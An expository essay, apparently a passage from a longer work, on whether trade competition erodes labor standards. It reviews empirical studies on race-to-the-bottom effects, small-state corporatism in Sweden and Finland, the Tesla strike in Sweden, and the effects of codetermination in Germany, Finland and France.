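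The model probably exaggerates the danger, as Im and McLaren acknowledge. In the model, strong rights can only repel investors, although they may also help a country develop a skilled workforce or improve a company's reputation with its customers. All host countries are also equally suitable, apart from each company's own costs. In their model of working conditions, Im and McLaren find that new rivals erode standards when they closely resemble the existing host and improve them when they are very different. When South Korea's minimum wage rose sharply in 2017 and 2018, Korean companies moved some production to subsidiaries elsewhere in East Asia but none to those on other continents. If Hall and Soskice are right that some German products depend on institutions few other countries have, there may be few real alternatives to a German factory.

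Im and McLaren also studied 149 countries between 1985 and 2002. Foreign investment generally rose and labor rights generally weakened, but rights did not weaken more where investment rose more. To isolate changes in investment that did not originate in the host country, they used the growth of investment from the same source countries into the rest of the world. On average, this measure predicted actual investment so poorly that the causal test is almost uninformative. It predicted investment much better in a model that accounted for distance from a country's competitors. In that model, rights tended to strengthen with investment where competitors were nearby and weaken with it where they were far away, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if neighboring countries were competing for investment by weakening labor rights.

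### What the statistical tests found

Researchers usually test for a race by checking whether a country's labor rights move with those of its competitors. They relate each country's score to a weighted average of other countries' scores, with larger weights for the countries that should matter most to it. A positive relationship could mean a race in either direction, so they also need to know whether rights were rising or falling.

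In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) applied this method to 135 countries over 17 years and concluded that countries lowered their standards when others did. The pattern was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak. It was clearer in labor practices than in laws, which suggests that governments kept their laws but enforced them less.

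An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati 2011), estimates the size of the effect in 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. It uses an index based on 37 kinds of violations of workers' rights to organize, bargain and strike. When larger economies are weighted more heavily, a one-point fall in every other country is associated with a 0.41-point fall in the country under study. A deterioration of one standard deviation abroad is associated with a 3.8 percent decline. The decline is 5.1 percent among countries with below-average rights. Among those with above-average rights, only labor practices respond clearly, by 0.8 percent.

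The weighted average of other countries' scores is nearly the same for every country in a given year, so a worldwide decline with some other cause could look like a race to the bottom. Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for a steady trend over time. When they removed everything common to all countries in each year, the relationship between a country's score and its competitors' average became strongly negative. They argue that this version is misleading because a country's own score does not count toward its competitors' average, so countries with strong rights automatically face lower averages than countries with weak ones. This objection is fair, but a result that depends so heavily on the treatment of time is weak evidence that governments were responding to one another.

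*Economic Competition, Policy Interdependence, and Labour Rights* (Wang, 2018) reached a similar conclusion for 1994–2009. Like a 2017 paper by Wang, it gave more weight to countries with similar exports. Labor practices deteriorated together among economic competitors, while each country's laws were largely independent of its competitors' laws. Wang attributes this difference to the reputational damage a government suffers when it openly weakens a law. The analysis did not remove lasting differences between countries, which could have influenced the result. In a separate study of autocracies, Wang found that political institutions such as parties and legislatures affected how laws responded to downward pressure, but not how practices did.

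Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi argue that these studies were too quick to infer a race, and identify five choices that could affect the answer:

1. **Directionality.** A race predicts that countries respond when rivals' standards fall, so they examined only cases in which rivals' practices had worsened overall since the previous year.
2. **Specificity.** Wang had compared exports in ten broad classes, one of which includes both wood products and steel. They used narrower ones.
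3. **Proportionality.** They gave more weight to rivals that export more, because Cambodia is likely to watch China more closely than China watches Cambodia.
4. **Exposure heterogeneity.** They let total competitive pressure differ between countries, since South Korea depends on world markets far more than North Korea does.
5. **Endogeneity.** Rivals influence each other, so they used the politics of competitor countries to predict those countries' practices and isolate influence running in one direction.

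They applied this design to 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and, with a different index, to 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. In the earlier period the estimated response to worsening practices among competitors was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025. In the later period it was −0.025, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. (The different weights mean that these numbers are not directly comparable with the 0.41 in the earlier study.)

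The five choices seem to explain only part of the disagreement. When Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi relaxed them one at a time, they found evidence of a race to the bottom only once, in a model using the ten broad export classes, and it was weak. Part of the disagreement may come from studying different kinds of competition. Davies and Vadlamannati chose weights to capture competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi chose weights to capture competition for export markets. Governments could plausibly cut standards to attract investment even if they do not cut them to increase exports. Davies and Vadlamannati add that politicians need only believe that lower standards attract investment for a race to begin.

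Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also tested for regulatory chill. If fear of competitors is holding standards down, governments should raise theirs once competitors do. They found no evidence of this. But the test assumes that unions or other groups are already pressing for improvements and will succeed as soon as the fear eases. Where such groups are weak, standards might stay low even after competitors raise theirs, and the test would not detect the chill.

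Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's finding concerns union rights and competition for export markets, not competition from imports, competition for foreign investment, or individual companies' decisions about their suppliers. Export competition could also affect wages, working hours and workplace safety differently from union rights. They do not explain why it had so little effect on union rights, but one possibility they raise is that some governments respond to cheaper rivals by improving labor practices as part of a move toward better products.

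### Evidence from rich countries

These indices mainly record whether workers can organize, bargain and strike. A rich democracy could make dismissals easier, or remove employee representatives from supervisory boards, with little effect on its score. *A race to the bottom?* (Olney 2013) is more relevant to such countries because it studies job protection in 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Weaker protection attracted more investment by American multinationals, and governments undercut one another's rules. This is consistent with the record in coordinated economies, which relaxed their employment rules in the 1990s while the coverage of their collective agreements hardly changed.

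Strict job protection can also keep companies in a country. Dewit, Görg and Montagna (2003), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, found that investors avoid countries whose rules are stricter than those at home, and that strict rules at home discourage companies from investing abroad. A government that relaxes its rules may therefore attract some foreign factories but lose some domestic ones.

Trade may also weaken organized labor even when no government lowers its labor standards. Mahutga, Gao and Pandian, in *Global Value Chains and Union Decline in Rich Democracies*, study companies in rich countries that buy from suppliers in poorer ones. They found a strong causal link between the spread of this practice and the decline of union membership, according to Mashiyama (2025), in *Sociologists link union decline to low-cost suppliers in less developed countries*. They argue that the effect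 should vary with how far a country coordinates wages and whether it has a "Ghent system", as Sweden and Denmark do. In these systems unions run the unemployment insurance funds, which gives workers a reason to join even when their employer could buy the same parts abroad.

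## Corporatism in small open economies

Krugman's figures came from an economy that exported about a tenth of its output. In Sweden or Belgium, exports now equal half of GDP or more, so a foreign slump or a cheaper rival threatens a much larger share of jobs. Yet several small countries like these built some of the world's strongest unions and largest welfare states, even though trade should wear down labor protections there if it does so anywhere.

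Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) is the best-known attempt to explain this. It covers Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Austria. By the early 1980s the average Norwegian or Dane had a higher standard of living than the average American, and the other five came close.

### Free trade with compensation

None of the seven small states could easily shut out imports. Their factories needed foreign machinery and had to export to pay for it, and a small country has little leverage if larger ones respond to its tariffs with their own. *Peter J. Katzenstein*, Sidenius's (1986) review of the book, summarizes its contrast between these countries and larger ones. The United States and Britain left most adjustment to the market but used occasional protection to push some of the cost onto foreigners. Japan and France tried to restructure their industries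 before competition forced them to. The small states lacked both the market power to shift costs abroad and the resources to rebuild whole industries.

Small corporatist states let competition in world markets determine which industries would shrink, and compensated people at home with measures including support for employment and investment, incomes policies (agreements to limit pay and price increases), a large public sector and generous social insurance. Free trade also appealed to these states politically, because a country that sells to many others depends less on any one powerful neighbor.

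Corporatism is regular bargaining over wages and social policy between national unions, employers' associations and the state. Katzenstein calls its form in small open economies democratic corporatism. A few central organizations represented most workers and firms, and they could trade a concession on wages for one on taxes or pensions.

The seven countries handled adaptation and compensation differently. Under liberal corporatism, firms adapt by operating worldwide and much of the compensation is private, while under social corporatism, adaptation takes place mainly at home and the state provides the compensation. In *Small States and Small States Revisited*, Katzenstein (2003) puts Switzerland, with its private banks, at the liberal end and Austria, with its nationalized industry, at the social end. The Netherlands and Belgium were closer to Switzerland, and Norway and Denmark closer to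 Austria. Sweden was in the middle because it had both internationally minded companies and strong unions. Sidenius doubted that the Netherlands belonged on the liberal side, and had more confidence in the contrast between small and large countries than in the contrast among the small ones.

Being small and open did not produce cooperation by itself. All seven countries had entered world markets by the early twentieth century, but they still had intense domestic conflict between the world wars. Business and labor compromised in six of them in the 1930s and 1940s. Austria instead fell into dictatorship, and its unions and employers began to cooperate only after 1945. Katzenstein thinks the decisive change was that people came to see their country as vulnerable. He complains that none of the book's early reviewers noticed this part of the argument.

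Iceland also suggests that openness is not enough. According to *The corporatist model and its value*, Iceland developed a narrower corporatism centered on business, without the culture of consensus found elsewhere, and its free-market experiment ended in an economic crash. Katzenstein's book did not include Iceland, Ireland or Finland, and the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba criticized it for drawing causal conclusions from a poorly designed comparison. Katzenstein later conceded that adding Ireland or Finland would have allowed stronger conclusions about some of the differences, but defended his choice of countries on historical grounds.

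### Why unions would hold wages back

The bargain depends on wage restraint. When pay rises at home, exporters in a small country cannot pass the increase on to foreign customers, so unions have to keep pay in line with what exporters can afford. In return, the state supports people who lose their jobs and helps them train for new ones. Workers who can count on this help have less reason to demand tariffs when a factory closes.

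A union might still prefer to take a large raise while others show restraint. The economist Mancur Olson argued that narrow interest groups often damage an economy in this way. He thought an "encompassing" organization, which represents a large part of society, has reason to hold back because its own members suffer much of the damage.

Suppose a union wins a pay rise beyond what productivity allows, giving each member an extra 100 kronor a month. For every member who gets the rise, the workforce loses 150 kronor through higher prices and lost export jobs, and this loss is spread evenly over all workers. If the union represents 5 percent of the workforce, its members bear only 7.50 of those 150 kronor, so they gain overall. If it represents 80 percent, they bear 120 kronor and would be better off without the rise. With these numbers, members benefit from wage restraint once their union represents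 more than two-thirds of all workers.

For several decades the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO) was large enough to think this way. In 1951, two of its economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, presented a plan to its congress. Unions would seek equal pay for equal work throughout the country, regardless of what individual firms could afford. The government would keep its budget tight to prevent inflation, and would retrain displaced workers and help them move.

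The plan deliberately put weak firms under pressure. For example, an hour's work might add 30 kronor of value in an old textile mill and 50 in a modern machinery plant. If each workplace bargained alone, wages might be 27 and 42 kronor. A common wage of 32 kronor would force the mill to modernize or close, and raise the machinery plant's profit from 8 to 18 kronor an hour, encouraging it to expand. The weavers would then need retraining and jobs in expanding plants. In this way, strong unions would speed up industrial change.

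Under the plan, the machinery workers would also forgo 10 kronor an hour in pay, which the plant's owners would keep as profit. In 1976 Meidner proposed moving part of such profits into funds that the unions would control. Employers fought the idea bitterly, and even the much weaker version that became law in the 1980s damaged their trust in the bargain.

Denmark protects workers' incomes more than their jobs, an approach called flexicurity. Employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. Members of an unemployment insurance fund can then receive up to 90 percent of their former pay for two years, although a ceiling makes the percentage much lower for people on average or high pay. In return, they must look for work and take part in training or other programs. The arrangement leaves a smaller divide between secure and insecure workers than in Germany, but it became less generous when a 2010 reform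 cut the benefit period from four years to two.

### Whether openness makes governments larger

If governments compensate people for the risks of trade, more open countries should have larger public sectors. *State Capacity and the Quality of Policies* calls this the compensation hypothesis and traces the evidence for it to the political scientist David Cameron, who studied 18 OECD countries in 1978. He found that a country's openness in 1960 was the best single predictor of how much its tax revenue grew, relative to GDP, over the next 15 years. Geoffrey Garrett later updated the analysis and extended it to capital markets. According to Katzenstein, Garrett's results suggest that governments could still make their own choices about equality and spending.

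With only 18 countries, it is hard to separate the effect of openness from the effects of strong unions or left-wing governments. Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found the same relationship in a much larger group of rich and poor countries, and proposed that public spending reduces the risk that comes with trade. If export prices fall by 10 percent relative to import prices, a country that exports half of its output loses about 5 percent of its income, while one that exports a tenth loses about 1 percent.

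If this explanation is right, openness should matter most where export prices are unstable or where a country exports only a few products. Like Hall and Gingerich, Rodrik tested for a positive interaction, in this case between openness and external risk. In Rodrik's working paper of the same name, the interaction was statistically significant, while openness alone lost its significance or became negative. Openness was therefore associated with larger government mainly where it brought risk. Rodrik's main measure, government consumption, is limited because it covers public services and public employees' pay but leaves out cash benefits, the most direct form of compensation.

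The economists Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg proposed in 1998 that openness and large government both result instead from being a small country. A parliament, a diplomatic service and a tax authority cost a lot however few people they serve. If such services cost 10 billion kronor a year, each person pays 1,000 kronor in a country of 10 million but 100 in a country of 100 million. Small countries also trade more because they cannot make everything they need. Openness and government size would then rise together even if no government compensated anyone. Jetter and Parmeter (2015) point out that proponents of each explanation found evidence for it.

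Some later estimates found a link between openness and government size even after allowing for a country's population, and population does not obviously explain why the link should depend on external risk. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) adds that trade goes with larger government where export prices are volatile and the country is democratic. This fits Katzenstein's history, since voters and organized workers have to be able to demand compensation.

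As trade grew, rich countries raised most of the extra money for social spending through taxes on wages and consumption and through borrowing, so workers paid for much of their own insurance and the cost did not necessarily fall on owners of capital. These studies also cannot show that corporatism survives trade, because a government can spend heavily on health and schools without negotiating with unions.

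### Sweden's crisis of the early 1990s

Swedish wage restraint failed in the 1980s. Employers in engineering left central bargaining in 1983, and unions then competed for raises in an overheated economy. Newly deregulated banks financed a property boom. When the boom collapsed, output fell every year from 1991 to 1993, and unemployment rose from under 2 percent to more than 8. In September 1992 the central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500 percent to defend the krona, but it gave up in November and the currency fell sharply.

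By then the national employers' confederation had stopped negotiating wages centrally and withdrawn its representatives from the boards of state agencies. Much of what Katzenstein had described seemed to have ended.

Reckless lending and pay settlements that exporters could not afford at a fixed exchange rate probably contributed more to the crisis than foreign competition did. But openness made these mistakes more damaging, and the response included real cuts. In 1993, for example, the government reduced unemployment benefits from 90 to 80 percent of former pay.

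Unions and employers then rebuilt wage coordination in another form. Under the Industry Agreement of 1997, manufacturing negotiators settle first, helped by independent chairs, and other sectors treat their percentage increase, called "the mark", as the norm. This gives even a fairly small union a reason for restraint. In the earlier example, a union with 5 percent of the workforce gained because each member bore only 7.50 of the 150 kronor. If every other union copies its settlement, each member still gains 100 kronor but bears the full 150.

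The mark held in 2023, even though Swedish consumer prices had risen by more than 10 percent in a year. Manufacturing unions settled for wage increases of 7.4 percent over two years, and the rest of the labor market largely followed.

Katzenstein interprets a similar Dutch episode as normal adjustment. Critics argued that Ruud Lubbers's governments had dismantled the Dutch welfare state after 1982. Katzenstein replied that small states repeatedly remake their institutions, and that the Dutch had already built and abandoned an elaborate system of economic planning by the mid-1950s. But if every cut counts as flexible adjustment, no reform could count as decline. It seems fairer to ask whether unions and employers still set pay for most workers after the reforms. In Sweden they do, through collective agreements that cover nearly nine in ten employees.

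However, Sweden changed course only after a crash, which lends some support to Sidenius's suspicion that corporatism produces more predictability than flexibility. Schwartz, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that managing an economy by negotiation requires a good deal of rule by experts, which can undermine the system's legitimacy and help provoke populist revolts.

### Finland's reforms and the strikes against them

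In Finland the pressure came from the government. Petteri Orpo's right-wing coalition took office in June 2023 with plans to limit strikes, make dismissal easier, reduce unemployment benefits the longer a person was out of work, and let more firms depart from national agreements through local bargaining. Unions responded with political strikes, which aim to change government policy rather than win concessions from an employer. The strikes stopped much of the country's foreign trade for four weeks in March and April 2024.

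The legislation passed despite the strikes. A law in force since May 2024 limits political strikes to 24 hours and raises the fines for unlawful action. Cuts to earnings-related unemployment benefits followed that September, and the easier dismissal rules took effect in January 2026.

Most Finnish labor disputes in 2024 were political strikes, according to Statistics Finland's *Majority of labour disputes in 2024 were political labour disputes* (2025), but there were no political strikes in 2025. Disputes over pay and conditions nevertheless pushed the number of working days lost up from 213,600 to 487,500, the third-highest total this century, according to Statistics Finland's *Statistics on labour disputes 2025* (2026). Manufacturing accounted for 92 percent of the days lost in 2025.

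Denmark, which has a slightly larger population than Finland, lost 4,700 days to work stoppages in 2025, according to Statistics Denmark's *Arbejdsstandsninger 2025* (2026). The comparison exaggerates the usual difference, since Denmark has also had years of major conflict, including 1998, 2008 and 2013. But Finland also had more disputes than its neighbors before the latest bargaining round. *Työtaistelutilasto 2024* (2025), a count by EK, the main Finnish employers' confederation, reported clearly more disputes and more illegal strikes in Finland than in Sweden.

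The Finnish government also intervened in wage setting with a law that prevents the national conciliator, who mediates in disputes, from proposing raises above the level set by the export industries. Sweden has a similar norm, the mark, but unions and employers created it themselves. SAK (2026), Finland's largest union confederation, complains that the limits on the conciliator and the new strike rules made the 2025 negotiations harder. It says that the manufacturing union had to strike to get the agreement that made other agreements possible, and it also blames close coordination among employers.

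The two sides still disagreed in late 2026. On December 1, Oksala (2026), in *Työrauhalainsäädännön uudistus oli onnistunut*, called the strike law a success on behalf of EK and compared the 2025 bargaining round favorably with that of 2023, the last before the reforms. The 2023 round is a better comparison than 2024, when fewer agreements were up for renewal, but the high number of days lost in 2025 makes it hard to say the law brought industrial peace. In August, SAK's *Förhandlingar är en uthållighetsgren där ihärdighet belönas* (2026) reported that the national conciliator, Nikolas Elomaa, rejected the claim that bargaining had become exceptionally difficult. In September, SAK (2026) accused the government of leaving behind the second-worst unemployment crisis in Finnish history, but high unemployment alone does not show what the labor reforms did.

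Collective bargaining therefore continues, but under rules that the unions opposed. The next parliamentary election, due in April 2027, will decide whether the reforms outlast the government that passed them. Corporatism depends on governments wanting the consent of unions and employers, and Orpo's government showed that a determined majority can legislate without it.

### The strike at Tesla

Swedish law does not oblige an employer to sign a collective agreement, and the state cannot extend an agreement to firms that refuse one. Unions instead rely on strikes, sympathy action and a widely shared expectation that employers will negotiate. The American carmaker Tesla tested that system when it refused to sign an agreement for the mechanics who service its cars in Sweden. Their union, IF Metall, called a strike on October 27, 2023.

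Social Europe's *Tesla outlasted the world's strongest union movement* reports that about 40 mechanics walked out at ten workshops, while The Next Web's *Tesla ended Sweden’s longest strike by buying out every last striker* reports about 120 at seven. Fourteen unions from four countries took sympathy action. Dockers refused to unload Tesla's cars, postal workers stopped its deliveries and electricians would not repair its charging stations.

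Tesla found ways around most of these measures. It brought in replacement mechanics from at least 14 European countries under EU rules on posted workers, who work temporarily in another member state. When dockers blocked the ships that carry its cars, it used lorries and passenger ferries. About 40 percent of the union members at Tesla did not join the strike, according to Social Europe.

By 2026 the state mediators had given up, and IF Metall's chief negotiator, Simon Petersson, thought that nothing the unions had tried directly threatened Tesla's business. Petersson explained in Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026) that the union decided to raise the pressure by sending strikers back to work and then calling them out again. Some strikers strongly opposed this plan. Buyouts, in which Tesla paid strikers to leave the company, increased once the plan began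 in June, first in Malmö and then elsewhere. The union had known of earlier buyouts but had not expected so many so quickly.

On August 13 IF Metall announced that it was ending the dispute because Tesla had bought out all its striking members, according to Reuters' *Sweden's IF Metall ends Tesla strike after carmaker buys out union members*. The action formally ended on August 19, after 1,027 days, without a collective agreement. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nesten tre år lang streik mot Tesla i Sverige er over* quotes Petersson calling the buyouts unprecedented in the Swedish labor market.

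The union also blamed itself. Its leader, Marie Nilsson, told Slørdal (2026), in *Tesla-streiken er over. Forbundsleder tar selvkritikk*, that it had waited too long to organize after Tesla arrived in Sweden in 2013. She called Tesla's opposition to collective agreements ideological. If she is right, the defeat is weak evidence about whether companies with agreements can compete. Tesla spent heavily to avoid one, and nothing in the dispute suggests that signing would have made its Swedish workshops unprofitable.

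Tesla was also unusually hard to pressure. Collective agreements cover 98 percent of blue-collar workers in Swedish firms of its size (about 400 employees). Social Europe argues that a similar firm with its factories and suppliers in Sweden would have negotiated within weeks. Tesla makes its cars elsewhere and could bring in cars and mechanics, so it depended much less on Swedish workers and suppliers than a domestic manufacturer does. Other multinationals with few local ties and enough money to sit out a strike could try to hold out too.

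## Codetermination and what it costs firms

A Swedish employer can refuse to sign a collective agreement, as Tesla did, but German law does not let employers opt out of codetermination. If the employees of a workplace elect a works council, management has to deal with it, and in large enough companies workers also elect part of the supervisory board. Owners therefore share control of their capital with people who did not invest it. If this costs them much, investors should prefer companies elsewhere, and competition should gradually weaken the institution.

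### What German law grants

In large German companies, an executive board typically runs the business day to day. The supervisory board can dismiss the executives and takes part in major decisions, such as large investments. Workers' share of its seats depends mainly on the company's size (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). Coal and steel companies have special rules, which IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, describes in *Laws on employee co-determination in German companies* (2018).

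| Company | Seats that workers elect | Who prevails if workers and shareholders disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 employees | None, with some exceptions | Shareholders |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders, by majority |
| More than 2,000 employees | Half | Shareholders, through the chair's casting vote |
| Coal, iron and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Half | A neutral member decides |

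In a company with more than 2,000 employees, a board of twelve has six members for the shareholders and six for the workers, and at least one of the workers' six comes from the managerial staff. If the vote is tied, the chair, who normally represents the shareholders, can vote again. IG Metall complains that shareholders have used this second vote to outvote workers too often in recent years, and wants to abolish it.

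Employees in Germany can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five workers, but they don't have to. According to Jäger and Schoefer, about 40 percent of German workers have one.

Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), an employer needs the council's consent on matters including daily working hours, overtime, leave schedules, equipment that can monitor employees, and the rules for performance pay. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. In companies with more than 20 employees, the council can also refuse consent to a hiring or a transfer, but only for reasons listed in the Act, and a labor court can overrule it.

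On other matters, the employer must inform and consult the council but remains free to decide. These include plans for new buildings, machinery and working methods, and the decision to close a plant, although the council can usually insist on compensation for workers who lose their jobs. The employer must also hear the council before every dismissal. If the council objects on one of the grounds in the Act, a worker who sues can usually stay in the job until the case ends, unless the employer persuades a court otherwise.

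Because of industry agreements, the council has little say over basic wages. Some agreements contain an opening clause that lets a company depart from them, and the council can then negotiate for the workers.

### The hold-up argument

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would deprive companies of capital. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) quotes Jensen and Meckling as writing that workers who gained control of a firm would begin "eating it up", turning its assets into consumption or personal property. Investors would then stop supplying money, causing "a significant reduction in the country's capital stock", higher unemployment and lower pay.

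Economists call the mechanism behind this prediction hold-up. Suppose a company can buy a machine for €100,000 that will earn €130,000 after running costs but before any extra pay for workers. Once the machine is in place, the company could resell it for only €40,000 if it stopped using it, so workers can bargain over the other €90,000. If they win half, they receive €45,000 and the company keeps €85,000, which is less than it paid for the machine. A company that foresees this will not buy the machine, and it and its workers together forgo a gain of €30,000.

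*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining 2019) sets out the general case, following a 1984 model by the economist Paul Grout. Let *c* be the price of the machine, *c′* its resale value and *φ* the share of the surplus that workers can win. The company will buy only if the machine earns at least *c* + (*c* − *c′*)*φ*/(1 − *φ*). For a machine that costs €100,000 and can be resold for €40,000, this threshold is €160,000 when workers can win half the surplus and €120,000 when they can win a quarter. If the company could resell the machine for its full price, the threshold would stay at €100,000 whatever share workers could win. Hold-up is therefore most serious for specialized equipment, which is hard to resell and which German manufacturers use a great deal.

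The argument assumes that codetermination gives workers more power over pay but no influence over investment. If worker directors help decide whether to buy the machine, they might agree in advance to take only €15,000, which would leave each side €15,000 better off. Jäger and colleagues showed that the prediction can reverse in a model where workers bargain over investment as well as wages, because too much influence could cause overinvestment. Workers who expect half the surplus would gain €25,000 from a machine that earned only €90,000, less than it cost, while the owners would lose €35,000.

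### The German cutoff of August 1994

Companies with worker directors tend to be larger, so a simple comparison of pay or investment would be misleading. A German reform created something closer to an experiment. Before 1994, nearly every stock corporation had to give workers a third of its supervisory board seats, however few people it employed. The government wanted to end this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, but the Social Democrats, who had a majority in the upper house, wanted to keep it. Under a last-minute compromise, companies founded before August 10, 1994 kept their worker directors permanently, while those founded later would have them only if they grew beyond 500 employees. An older company could not escape the rule by re-forming as a new stock corporation.

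Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years of the cutoff. They also examined more than 12,000 limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check whether companies founded before and after that date differed for other reasons. The reform changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29 percent of the seats in those founded before the cutoff and about 3 percent in those founded after it.

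Wages hardly differed. After adjusting for the kinds of workers each company employed, the researchers estimated that worker directors raised a company's pay by 0.4 to 2.3 percent, but none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. The simple comparison of older and newer companies rules out an increase above about 4 percent, while a more demanding method rules out only increases above 8.4 percent. By contrast, estimates of the union pay advantage in the United States are typically 10 to 20 percent.

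Worker directors also made no detectable difference to how much of a company's success workers captured in pay. Companies with 10 percent higher output per worker paid roughly 0.7 percent more. Hold-up requires workers to gain bargaining power over pay, which workers at these companies apparently did not.

The predicted loss of capital did not appear either. Companies with worker directors had more fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and patents, and the estimated difference was about half or more. The margin of error was so wide that the true difference could be zero, but the increase was statistically clearer for assets per employee. (The data record how much capital companies held, not how much they invested each year.)

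In an early version of the study, from November 2019, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining presented higher capital formation as their central finding, with fixed capital 40 to 50 percent larger and output per worker 16 to 21 percent higher. They revised the paper in August 2020, before its journal publication in 2021, using a smaller sample and concentrating on wages. The estimated gain in output per worker fell to between 2 and 8 percent, with a standard error of more than 11 points. The estimates for fixed assets did not shrink, but they were too imprecise to support the original claim. The evidence weighs against a large loss of capital but does not establish that worker directors caused an increase.

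The study found no clear effect on profits, but it had no data on dividends or company valuations, so owners could still have lost in ways it did not measure. In a 2019 summary of the research, Jäger and colleagues acknowledged that worker directors might hold on to money that shareholders would rather take out of the company, or support managers who want to expand the business too far.

### Finland's weaker right to representation

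Finland introduced a milder form of codetermination in 1991, for companies with at least 150 employees. Workers and management could negotiate the arrangement, and most chose an advisory council. If they did not agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on the board or in the management group, whichever the company preferred. Even in those seats, their representatives had no say over wages, strikes or the choice of managers.

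*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compares companies above and below the 150-employee threshold before and after the law. Companies adopted the new right quickly, and by spring 1992 about 81 percent of those with 150 to 199 employees had worker representation or were planning it.

Output per worker rose by about 7 percent relative to the smaller companies, with a standard error of about 3 points. The share of workers who left a job each year for unemployment or other nonemployment fell by around 2 percentage points, a reduction of about 14 percent. Moves to other employers hardly changed. Wages rose slightly, but the estimates were only marginally significant. Profit margins stayed the same.

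Finland was in a deep recession for much of this period, so some of these effects, especially the fall in job losses, may not occur in normal times. Harju and colleagues found no sign that the larger companies had been less exposed to the downturn. Representatives described their work as mainly communication and cooperation, with no direct power to make decisions.

### France, where labor relations are more hostile

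German and Nordic employers generally have cooperative relations with their workers, which might explain why codetermination causes them so little trouble. French labor relations are much more adversarial. A 2013 law required companies with at least 5,000 employees to appoint worker directors, and a 2015 law lowered the threshold to 1,000 employees in France. A company needed only one worker director, or two if its board had twelve or more members.

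*A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) studies companies near the new threshold of 1,000 employees. An older rule used the same threshold. Since 2002, companies with at least 1,000 employees had been required to offer workers they laid off four to twelve months of leave for training and job search. The paper therefore measures how the difference between companies just above and just below the threshold changed after 2015. This isolates the effect of worker directors if the effect of the older rule stayed constant.

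The clearest change was in temporary employment. In five of six estimates, the share of workers on fixed-term contracts fell by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, from about 5 percent. Only one estimate showed a statistically clear fall in the rate at which workers left their companies. The effects on wages were mostly indistinguishable from zero, and there was no apparent damage to productivity, profits or investment.

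Companies had until their first general meeting after January 1, 2017 to appoint the new directors, and the data end in 2019. One or two directors may have been too few to change much in that time. The French results suggest that a little worker representation need not harm companies even where labor relations are poor, but they do not show what would happen if French workers held a third or half of the seats.

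### Effects beyond individual companies

Comparisons between companies with and without worker directors could miss effects that spread through a whole economy. If worker directors raised pay, for example, other companies might have to match the increase to keep their staff, and the two groups would look alike even though both paid more.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer looked for such effects in ten national reforms that either introduced board representation or strengthened existing codetermination, using data from 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. For each reform, they combined other countries into a comparison group whose earlier growth, wages, productivity, investment and labor share resembled those of the reforming country.

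In the ten years after a reform, they found no clear effect on capital formation, labor's share of national income, or the growth of wages, productivity or income per head. Strikes did not become less common either, which casts some doubt on the idea that codetermination makes labor relations more peaceful.

This evidence is less precise than the company studies. Governments often passed the reforms during crises and alongside other laws. Most of them codified or extended arrangements that some companies already had. A Finnish reform of 1978 and a Dutch one of 1979 came closest to introducing codetermination from scratch, but their effects do not appear to have been larger.

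### Whether companies try to avoid it

If a rule becomes expensive for companies at a certain size, some will stop growing just before they reach it. Some French companies stay just below 50 employees, where a range of labor rules other than codetermination begins to apply. In their 2021 review, Jäger and colleagues list six studies from Germany, Norway and Finland that looked for the same pattern at codetermination thresholds, and none found it. Mina and colleagues did not find it in France either.

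German entrepreneurs also did not noticeably wait until after August 10, 1994 to found their stock corporations. But this is weak evidence of their preferences, because politicians reached the compromise only in late May and hardly anyone could have planned for it.

Surveys of managers are consistent with a modest cost. In one survey, 71 percent of German executives opposed abolishing the requirement that workers hold a third of board seats. They were less favorable toward boards where workers held half the seats. Employers' associations officially opposed all such requirements.

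But a company can resist codetermination without limiting its size. Some choose a legal form that the law doesn't cover, and Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), a foundation close to the German unions, counts more than 800 that unlawfully ignore the one-third rule. In Finland, workers in eligible companies without representation most often told researchers that they lacked it because their employer opposed it. The lack of bunching suggests that codetermination is too small a burden for most companies to give up growth to avoid it, but some employers evidently think it is worth avoiding by easier means.

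### Efficient, or merely weak

Codetermination may cost firms little because it is efficient, as Hall and Soskice's account of German firms implies, or because it gives workers too little authority to take much from the owners.

These readings have different implications for the convergence thesis. If codetermination makes companies more productive, competition may help to preserve it. If it is weak, its survival shows that a rule with little effect on profits can withstand competition, but we can infer much less from it about rules that would seriously restrict what owners can do.

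Jäger and colleagues offer three explanations in the review: the laws transfer little authority, many European employers already involve workers informally, and unions, industry agreements and labor regulations may leave little for codetermination to add.

The evidence that worker directors have limited authority is fairly strong. Shareholders who vote together can outvote workers on almost every board. Fewer than 5 percent of Finnish board-level worker representatives thought they could affect company strategy, and only 15 percent thought they could affect wages. Managing directors in Sweden described worker directors as inactive in discussions of strategy. Danish representatives were more confident, with 55 percent claiming reasonable or high influence. German supervisory boards reportedly take most decisions unanimously, but this could mean either that workers persuade the other members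 or that they see no point in a vote they would lose.

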